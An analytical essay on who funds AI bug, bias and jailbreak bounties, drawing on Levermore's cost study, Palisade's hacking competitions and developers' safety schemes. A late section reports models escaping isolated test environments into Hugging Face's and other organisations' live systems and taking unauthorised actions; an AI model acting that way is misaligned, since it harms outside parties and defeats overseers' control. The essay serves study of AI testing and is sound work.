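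British officials have encouraged companies to pay for reports themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre broadly welcomed OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for finding ways around their safeguards.

### China's official crowd test

In September 2025, China's national internet emergency centre, CNCERT, announced the results of a public test of AI models. Outside hackers examined 15 models and applications from ten Chinese companies and found 281 flaws, 177 of them specific to large language models. The test was meant to protect the public as well as improve the products, since CNCERT's job is to deal with threats to the country's networks. It is unclear who paid the hackers, or how much, so the test is weaker evidence of government funding than the Pentagon's contest.

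China also has a new alliance that plans common rules for finding, reporting, handling, disclosing and sharing AI vulnerabilities, according to ITBear's *启明星辰成人工智能安全漏洞治理联盟首批成员 共筑AI安全生态* (2026). The security company Venustech is one of its first members.

### Bias bounties after Twitter

After Twitter's contest in 2021, the research firm Forrester predicted that Google, Microsoft, banks and healthcare companies would introduce bias bounties in 2022, according to RetailWire's *Companies place ‘bias bounties’ on AI algorithms*. Communications of the ACM's *First, There Were Bug Bounties. Now, Here Come the Bias Bounties* later said that other companies had followed Twitter.

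For their 2025 survey, Kucenko and colleagues searched the web and three academic databases and found only five bias bounty programmes. American organisations ran all five as temporary contests, with prize pools of $7,000 to $24,000. The search could have missed private schemes, but it would probably have found a large public programme at Google or a major bank.

Nonprofits and volunteers took over some of the work. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's ethics team, helped start a group called Bias Buccaneers. In an entry for OECD OPSI, a public-sector innovation observatory, the group listed Microsoft, Twitter, Splunk, Oracle and the US standards agency NIST among those involved in planning its first bounty. The group also had "soft commitments" from companies and conferences for at least two more bounties in 2023.

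Chowdhury also co-founded Humane Intelligence, which announced ten bias bounties with support from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. The first offered $10,000 in prizes. Entrants had to use data from the 2023 DEF CON exercise to build a model that estimated whether a prompt would lead a chatbot to give a biased, false or misleading answer. Finding a new biased answer was not enough to win. According to Zoom's *Humane Intelligence*, the company gave a small cash grant for a later bounty on accessibility.

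Google and Zoom both sell AI products, so their grants are charitable money from within the industry. The Rockefeller Foundation is more clearly an outside funder. According to its grant record, it contributed to the costs of the Algorithmic Justice League's "Algorithmic Vulnerability Bounty", a platform for people and companies to identify and address harms from algorithms. The record does not separate rewards from the cost of building the platform. The Algorithmic Justice League had studied the field with help from HackerOne's leaders and the people behind Hack the Pentagon, and found that only a few bounty organisers were extending their schemes to social harms.

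Rockefeller also funded a contest at Stanford University with prizes of up to $25,000. Stanford HAI, one of the two centres that ran it, wanted better tools for checking whether AI systems in use illegally discriminate. Like Humane Intelligence's first challenge, the contest rewarded methods of finding flaws.

### Donors worried about severe risks

Levermore's study for Rethink Priorities estimated that a trial bounty would cost $50,000 to $500,000, plus one to six months of full-time work. Large donors concerned with AI risk could afford that. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, made about $40m available for technical safety research in a single call for proposals that year, and $500,000 would have been 1.25% of it. The call's topics included jailbreaks, but the money was for research projects.

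Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, supported the SafeBench competition, which the Center for AI Safety launched in 2024. The $250,000 in prizes went to new benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. A benchmark can reveal flaws in many models, but entrants could not win by submitting a single jailbreak, however good.

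The Inverse Scaling Prize came closer to a bounty. In 2022, a group of researchers with philanthropic backing offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. Entrants had to show the failure with data. The judges awarded 11 prizes of $5,000 each and none of the larger prizes, which required more important findings. Like a bounty, the contest paid outsiders for evidence of bad behaviour in models they had not built, but its purpose was to find a general pattern that researchers could study, and no developer had to confirm or fix anything.

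The Frontier Model Forum announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10m from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists, including Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The fund makes grants for research on evaluating and red-teaming models. Tallinn also provides most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly supports organisations. One of its grants could help a testing group run a bounty, though the group would decide how to spend the money.

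Mozilla is harder to classify. A nonprofit foundation owns its businesses, but the rewards that its 0DIN programme pays are partly a commercial investment.

These examples do not rule out that safety-motivated donors have paid for a jailbreak, since a testing group could have used general funding to pay for one. The difference in what they openly offer is still large.

| Funder | What the money bought | Amount | Type of payment |
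|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense | Examples of bias in an open-source chatbot | $24,000 in prizes | Reward for flaws |
| UK AI Security Institute | Dangerous-capability tests and agent tools | About £3,000–£15,000 per successful test | Commission |
| Google.org | Tools that predict bad answers | $10,000 in the first contest's prizes | Research prize |
| Schmidt Sciences | Safety benchmarks | $250,000 in prizes | Research prize |
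| Philanthropic backers of the Inverse Scaling Prize | Tasks on which larger models do worse | $55,000 awarded | Research prize close to a bounty |
| Rockefeller Foundation | Tools for detecting discrimination | Prizes of up to $25,000 | Research prize |
| Rockefeller Foundation | The Algorithmic Justice League's bounty platform | – | Mainly reporting infrastructure |

### Paying for somewhere to report

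Bug hunters who aren't paid still need someone to read their reports. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined, four each accepted reports about only one developer's products. The other eight accepted them about any AI system, and most of these eight belonged to public bodies, research centres or nonprofits. One of the eight, the coordination centre CERT/CC, relies on US government funding.

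These systems are useful when a developer has no reporting channel, as was true of 36% of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied. But many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know which channels existed, and even more had not heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC. More money for rewards would not help people who don't know where to report. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports.

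The US government has recently put more effort into coordination. On 14 July 2026, the Trump administration launched a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE with AI developers, open-source software providers and operators of critical infrastructure, according to ML Strategies, a consulting firm. It uses AI models to analyse vulnerability data and sends out the most urgent warnings and fixes. It handles flaws in software, including any found by AI, but not flaws in how AI models behave. A similar body for jailbreaks would need different experts and stricter limits on who received the details.

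### Bounties for software that nobody owns

Much of the internet runs on free software that volunteers maintain. A company that uses it benefits when someone finds a flaw, but so do thousands of other users, and each would prefer somebody else to pay.

Microsoft and Facebook backed the Internet Bug Bounty in 2013 to reward people who found flaws in widely used software, whoever maintained it. HackerOne hosted the scheme. In 2014, it paid $15,000 for the discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that exposed private data on a large share of the world's websites. In 2017, the Ford Foundation, a charity, gave $100,000 towards rewards, the same amount that Facebook and GitHub each gave. The scheme later split each award, with 80% going to the person who found the flaw and 20% to the software project that had to fix it.

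Germany's government began funding open-source software through the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022, on the grounds that the state and the economy depend on it much as they depend on roads. The fund's software security programme combines bounties, hosted by the European platform YesWeHack, with professional audits and help for the maintainers who fix the flaws. The draft Great American AI Act, published by the office of Rep. Obernolte, includes a section on supporting maintainers of critical open-source software.

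Funding that covers only rewards can leave a project's maintainers worse off. The Internet Bug Bounty offered rewards for finding flaws in curl, a data-transfer tool built into billions of devices. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended its bounty in January 2026 because of the number of worthless reports, many of them written by AI. The rewards had cost curl nothing, but its small team had to read every report.

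### What carries over to openly released models

When a developer openly releases a model, it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. As with free software, many organisations may use the model without paying the developer, and they may still depend on an old version after the developer has lost interest in it. An outside funder could pay people who find flaws in a popular model and share their reports with everyone who uses it.

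Independent bounties are easier to organise when a model is openly released. Levermore advised independent organisers to check the legal risks of running a contest on another company's AI system. Hunters can test an open model on their own computers, where they need no account and cannot reach other people's data. The Pentagon's contest shows that an organisation can run a bounty on an open model it uses but did not develop.

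The weak point in funding bounties for open models is repair. When volunteers fix OpenSSL, users can install the new version and keep everything else the same. A corrected model may behave differently in many other ways, and the developer may never produce one. Some users would instead add a filter, change their instructions to the model or switch to another. Suppose 1,000 companies use an open model, a flaw would cost each of them an average of $100, and finding it costs $20,000. If every company acts on the report, it prevents $100,000 in losses. If only one in ten does, it prevents $10,000, which is less than the funder spent. The funder would therefore have to pay for warnings and repairs as well as rewards, as Germany does for software.

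The approach suits flaws that hurt the people who run the model, such as bias in hiring or a weakness to prompt injection, because those people have a reason to act. It is much less suitable for jailbreaks that get help with weapons. Someone who wants dangerous help from an open model can keep using an old copy after everyone else has updated theirs. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing, so paying $35,000 for a prompt they do not need would make little sense.

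Outside money would do more to reduce severe risks if it were spent before a model's weights are public. In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, said that its model GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would use the time to test and strengthen its controls. Two weeks is long enough for a short bounty, since someone passed all eight levels of Anthropic's public challenge in six days. Hunters would need to test what the model can do with its safeguards removed, because other people will be able to remove them after release. Such a bounty would also need the developer's consent and a real chance that the developer would delay the release again if the results were bad.

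### Scoring developers instead of paying hunters

A nonprofit can also try to get developers to pay for bounties themselves. The Future of Life Institute includes "Bug bounty on universal jailbreaks" among the indicators in its AI Safety Index, which grades companies on how they manage risk. For the July 2025 edition, it recorded what each of seven developers offered and linked to the companies' own pages as evidence.

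The wording is narrow enough that companies don't get credit for just any bug bounty. For example, the institute recorded the limits of Google's and Meta's schemes, and at OpenAI it found only an early-access programme for safety researchers, with no announced payments.

This costs far less than funding a bounty, and it reaches companies that would never accept a donor's help. The index covers DeepSeek, Zhipu and Meta, which have all released open models, as well as xAI.

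The indicator's main weakness is that it gives a company credit for having a scheme, however little the scheme pays out. A developer could get credit for offering a large reward even if it admitted ten hunters and rejected everything they sent. The institute could make the comparison harder to manipulate by asking how many people took part, how many reports earned a reward and how long fixes took. OpenAI has not published these figures for its biology bounties, so merely asking for them would put some pressure on it to publish them.

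## Whether schemes depend on safety-motivated people

Public scores may push more developers to open bounties. In 2023, Levermore was unsure whether that would be good. While writing his study for Rethink Priorities, he at first expected groups worried about catastrophic risk to set up a few trial bounties, and people without that worry to expand them into a much larger practice. He thought testing might then continue even after models had become dangerous to test. If he had kept believing this, he would have considered advising against even a trial.

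He came to think it unlikely for three reasons:

1. Bounties for machine-learning systems would probably not be profitable for the organiser.
2. Developers or philanthropists would probably have to be involved, and concern about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable disaster, strongly influences both.
3. Bias bounties had not spread beyond "the people who already cared a lot about AI bias".

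The lack of profit therefore made schemes harder to fund, but it was also a safeguard. Levermore wanted organisers to review their schemes every year, asking whether AI progress had made public testing more dangerous and how much access hunters could safely have. They should stop if the danger became too great, which he thought possible but unlikely. Organisers who had opened a bounty to prevent a catastrophe would not want to cause one, and they would not have the financial reason to delay stopping that a company making money from its bounty would have.

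This is reassuring only if bounties cannot survive without safety-minded people, and if those people notice the danger in time and are willing to stop. Levermore's three reasons support only the first condition.

### Have bounties been unprofitable?

No large developer has published an estimate of what its AI bounty saved, so outsiders can judge whether bounties are profitable only from what companies do. Piao and colleagues found that only five companies had made AI-related changes to their reporting policies by the end of 2022, but seven did so in 2023, at least 20 in 2024 and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025. Thirteen of the companies that made changes in 2024 explicitly added AI flaws to the issues they accept.

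Most of this growth concerns flaws that expose data or accounts, but Levermore's forecast covered only safety bounties, which he defined as bounties for bad behaviour by a model. He knew that OpenAI already paid for reports of security flaws in the software around its models. Agents have since blurred this distinction, because a misbehaving agent can expose a customer's files and lose the developer that customer. The big developers now routinely pay for reports of such flaws, and Levermore's first reason looks wrong for them.

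Weapons jailbreaks are a less clear case. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised their rewards, so they presumably think the findings are worth the money. But the sums are small for companies of their size. Ten rewards of $50,000 in a year would cost OpenAI $500,000, which it could spend out of conviction, for publicity or as a kind of insurance, without working out whether it got the money back.

Levermore's prediction has held up best for deception and other behaviour that does not immediately harm customers. The large developers' public bounties still have no separate category for such behaviour.

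### Security teams and safety teams

Most of the large public schemes grew out of security work. OpenAI addressed its 2023 bounty to security researchers and "ethical hackers", and told them they would help keep its systems and users secure. Google, Microsoft and Meta extended bounty programmes they already ran for software flaws or abuse. People in these teams would have a reason to pay for a report of a hijacked agent whatever they thought about the risk of AI causing human extinction.

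The jailbreak bounties have a different origin. Anthropic says it wants to find universal jailbreaks in models covered by "ASL-3", its safeguards against weapons misuse. It takes reports of ordinary software vulnerabilities through a separate channel. OpenAI describes its biology bounty as part of its work on safeguards for advanced biology capabilities. Its public Safety Bug Bounty is mixed, since the company's safety and security teams share the triage.

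Levermore was therefore right that developers would be involved, but concern about existential risk explains only some of their schemes. It also does not predict very well which developers pay for jailbreaks. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, had been giving similar warnings for years. Yet the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists only Anthropic as having a jailbreak bounty, though OpenAI opened one that month.

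Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu had no jailbreak bounty either. This might suggest that a company needs some concern about catastrophe before it will pay for one, even if concern alone is not enough. But all three had released open models, for which a jailbreak bounty is less useful, and seven companies are too few to separate the two explanations.

### Telling profit from concern

Companies' own statements reveal little about whether concern for safety motivates them. When OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026, Hale (2026), in *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*, linked the decision to growing worries about AI attacks. A company would give that reason whether it feared losing customers or causing a catastrophe.

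A company's statement that its bounty is for safety is weak evidence of sincere concern, as a rough calculation with invented percentages shows. Suppose 99% of sincerely concerned companies would make that statement, and 95% of companies interested only in profit would too. An observer who began with even odds would, after hearing it, put the chance of sincere concern at only 51%. Now suppose 20% of concerned companies would pay for examples of harmless-looking deception, but only 2% of the others would. Seeing a company do this could raise the observer's estimate from 50% to 91%. An action that a profit-seeking company would rarely take is better evidence than a statement that nearly any company would make.

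A company that paid people to find flaws in rivals' models, or published a bounty result that delayed its own product, would probably be acting on more than profit. A bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks at a developer that had dismissed catastrophic risk would be evidence for the commercial explanation, especially if no regulator had asked for it.

In November 2022, a new owner dismissed most of the Twitter ethics team that had championed the company's 2021 bias contest, and the company never held another. This fits Levermore's view that bias bounties depended on a few people who cared. But the dismissals may not be why the contest was never repeated, because the team had already gone more than a year without holding a second one.

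Levermore's third reason was correct about bias. Bounties for bias, such as an early one by Queer in AI that Longpre and colleagues mention, have remained few and temporary, though Piao and colleagues found that some companies set prices for bias flaws in 2024. Bias was a less reliable guide to other harms. Bounties for biology jailbreaks spread from one leading developer to another and became permanent, although the victims would also be mostly outsiders. Companies have a reason to treat the two differently, because a government is much more likely to shut down a product over a weapon than over an unfair picture crop.

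### Would safety-minded people stop in time?

Levermore wanted professionals, who worked in sealed environments, to help organise any capability bounty, because a careless hunter might test a dangerous capability on real systems.

In the summer of 2026, professional testing went wrong several times. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source models. This led Anthropic to review its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and entered an outside organisation's real systems. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by early September.

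The models in the three cases were running without their cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their capabilities. A misconfiguration in an outside supplier's test environment had left them connected to the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists poor operational security as a partial cause, along with two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

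These organisations take severe risks from AI more seriously than most, and Levermore trusted people like them to notice danger. Their concern did not prevent the break-ins, though it may have helped them investigate and publish more quickly afterwards. A scheme's safety seems to depend at least as much on competent engineering as on good motives.

The incidents suggest that professional testing is less safe than Levermore assumed, but not that public testing is any safer. If each test session had a one in 10,000 chance of an escape, a professional team that ran 100 sessions would have about a 1% chance of at least one escape. A public contest in which 2,000 people ran five sessions each would have a 63% chance. The contest would need much better containment to be as safe as the professional team.

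The danger depends on the kind of bounty. In a biology jailbreak scheme, the model produces text and its safeguards are on, so the main risk is that someone learns or leaks a working method. An agent contest adds the risk of harmful actions. Gray Swan runs its contests in simulated environments that it and outside testers first try to break out of, according to Kahn. On the public Arena, only guardrailed models are available, a human must be in charge of every agent, and Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent. Commercial organisers are not necessarily careless, since Gray Swan is a business with investors and would lose customers if an agent escaped.

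Bounties for showing what a model can do without safeguards are the most dangerous kind, because hunters try to make a capable agent as effective as possible. They are also the closest to the design Levermore preferred.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published terms for their jailbreak schemes mention the yearly safety review he recommended. Both companies made temporary schemes ongoing as their models improved. That may well be sensible for jailbreaks, since a public product needs testing for as long as people can use it. But there is little sign so far that either company treats its bounty as a trial it would end if models became too capable.

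### Levermore's three models and their costs

A donor who still wants to pay for a bounty can start from the three designs that Levermore costed.

| | Independent capability bounty | Contest judged by a developer | Vetted hunters on private systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to earn a reward | Show a dangerous capability that professional testers had missed | Convince a panel that a flaw matters | Meet a mixture of criteria during a one-week visit |
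| Size of each reward | $1,000 to $1m | $100 to $10,000 | Up to $100,000 |
| Expected rewards in total | $500,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Travel and similar costs | – | – | $60,000 for 20 people |
| Staff time, adding up his items | Four months | One month | Six months |
| Staff time, his stated total | Four months | One and a half months | Four months |

His staff totals for the two designs on the right do not match the items he lists. Based on the items, and assuming $12,500 a month per staff member, the capability bounty would cost $550,000, the judged contest $62,500 and the visit by vetted hunters $335,000. These are rough estimates. For example, he arrived at the $1m maximum by dividing a suggested $10m pilot prize for alignment research by ten, because he thought finding a capability was less valuable than progress on alignment. He also expected nobody to win a top prize.

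Developers have since paid for schemes much like the two cheaper designs, but without giving vetted hunters the deeper access to a model's workings that Levermore intended. Only the independent capability bounty still lacks a regular funder.

### A capability bounty for $7,500

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tried something similar in March 2025 on a small fraction of Levermore's budget. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two hacking competitions in which AI agents competed against human teams. Palisade offered $7,500 in prizes to the teams that built the agents.

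The purpose was "elicitation", or getting the best performance a model can give. Testers can badly underestimate a model if they connect it to the wrong tools. In one test by Meta, models exploited a common type of memory error only 5% of the time. A Google team later raised the figure to 100% by changing the agent around the model. A developer that relies on the lower figure may release a model it wrongly believes to be harmless.

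In the first competition, four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges, and the best one ranked 20th out of 403 registered teams. The second-best agent was a standard coding agent that Palisade's staff had simply told to solve hacking challenges, so outsiders added little that the organiser could not have found alone. An outside team that said it had spent about 500 hours on its agent solved no more challenges than a participant who had spent 17 hours.

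The second competition was harder and gives a stronger reason to ask outsiders. The 500-hour agent solved 20 of 62 challenges, while Palisade's best solved five. Palisade had not designed its agents to connect to other machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. If Palisade had published only its own results, this mistake would have led readers to think AI was much weaker at hacking than it was.

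Prize money probably did not attract the strongest team, which would have earned $15 an hour even if it had won the entire $7,500. Palisade invited nine startups that build hacking agents, expecting them to want the publicity, but none accepted. One startup and three individuals came forward uninvited. A donor with $500,000 might attract more specialists, but Palisade's experience suggests that many already have customers and don't need to prove themselves in public.

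Petrov and Volkov recommend modest funding for AI tracks at existing hacking competitions, of which there are hundreds each year. These tracks need no special access from developers, but repeating them now would be riskier, because the agents in 2025 could reliably manage only tasks that took a typical human competitor about an hour. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* later suggested bounties for showing that models can copy themselves in controlled conditions, but called the idea "very underdeveloped".

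### Rewards, triage, shared tools or audits

Reward money is useful only if someone has time to read the reports. In 2025, Britain's cybersecurity centre and AI Security Institute welcomed jailbreak bounties but warned of significant triage costs, Infosecurity Magazine reported. They also said that a developer should have good basic security before it opens a scheme, and that running a scheme does not in itself make a model safer.

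AI-written reports have made the shortage of staff worse. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after receiving a large number of them (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

Suppose a scheme receives 3,000 reports a year, of which 5% are valid, and has one employee who can check 1,300. She will find about 65 valid reports and leave another 85 unchecked. If a donor adds $150,000 to the rewards, the scheme will mainly get more unchecked reports. If the donor spends it on a second employee instead, the scheme will find another 65 valid reports at about $2,300 each. Funding staff makes most sense at an independent coordinator or a volunteer software project, since OpenAI and Google can afford their own triage staff.

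A shared reporting tool such as FLARE-AI could make each report useful to more developers, but it also depends on the people who receive the reports having time to act on them.

Audits and expert tests can go deeper. According to Burges Salmon, a law firm, the UK institute had access to versions of OpenAI's models that would not refuse requests, and could read the reasoning of the system that monitored them. It found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in the biology safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent. CAISI, the American institute, found two new flaws in ChatGPT agent and combined them with a hijacking technique in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

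That record is impressive next to the six rewards OpenAI's safety bounty had paid by June 2026, but the testers were looking for different flaws and had access that public hunters don't get and money alone will not buy. The number of flaws found by OpenAI's biology bounties would be the fairer comparison, but OpenAI has not said what it is.

Levermore acknowledged that he did not attempt a full comparison between bounties and their alternatives. He reported that OpenAI had spent only 1–10% as much time on its 2022 feedback contest as on external red teaming and audits of GPT-4, so the contest's poor results may reflect the limited effort more than the format. No later study seems to have compared what a donor would get from spending the same sum on rewards, triage or audits. The June 2026 critique recommends that developers study whether their bounties help at all, because they may make a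 "negligible difference". A donor could fund that study for much less than $500,000, but developers would have to share their records.

### When a donation replaces company money

A donation to a bounty may just save the developer money. Suppose a donor gives $500,000 for weapons jailbreaks, and the developer cuts its own spending on those bounties by $400,000. Hunters receive only $100,000 more, so each additional dollar of rewards costs the donor $5. If the donation went instead to a flaw that the developer had planned to spend little on, the developer might cut only $50,000, and each additional dollar would cost the donor about $1.11.

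The risk of replacement is high for weapons jailbreaks at OpenAI and Anthropic, since both have raised their rewards without a donor's help. It is also high for conventional security, where OpenAI has done the same. One of Levermore's contacts predicted that companies would pay for work on misuse themselves, and these two largely have. A donor can reduce the risk by paying only for flaws outside the company's published scope. Offering to match any increase in the company's own budget would also help, but someone would have to verify the budget.

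The argument from neglect is therefore strongest for deception, bias and unexpected capabilities. It is also hard to decide what counts as deception or bias. Gleave suggests that hunters propose a demonstration and agree a price in advance, which would suit a donor here. Levermore's example was a hunter who offers to show that a model flatters people more or less depending on their apparent sex.

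Independence is another reason for donors to fund bounties. Gleave told Levermore that avoiding bad incentives was one of the largest benefits of bounties over other kinds of testing. But if a donor adds money to a developer's own scheme, the developer still chooses the scope and judges the reports, so a donor who wants independence has to fund an outside organiser.

The argument that bounties develop new talent is weaker than it was in 2023. Levermore hoped that bounties would train people who could later work as auditors or red teamers, even if their reports told developers nothing new. His capability bounty would have included easier targets to help organisers spot promising beginners. Gray Swan now does much of this commercially, and its chief executive, Fredrikson, told Kahn that an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience.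 Levermore expected bounties to become less useful for developing talent as models became more capable.

An outside organiser also has to decide what to do if a developer objects. Levermore feared that running a capability bounty without the developer's consent would damage trust between safety groups and developers. He advised organisers to ask for consent first, and to go ahead without it only if the developer refused for reasons other than "reasonable safety concerns". An organiser might have dismissed such concerns as an excuse in 2023, but doing so would be much harder after the break-in at Hugging Face.
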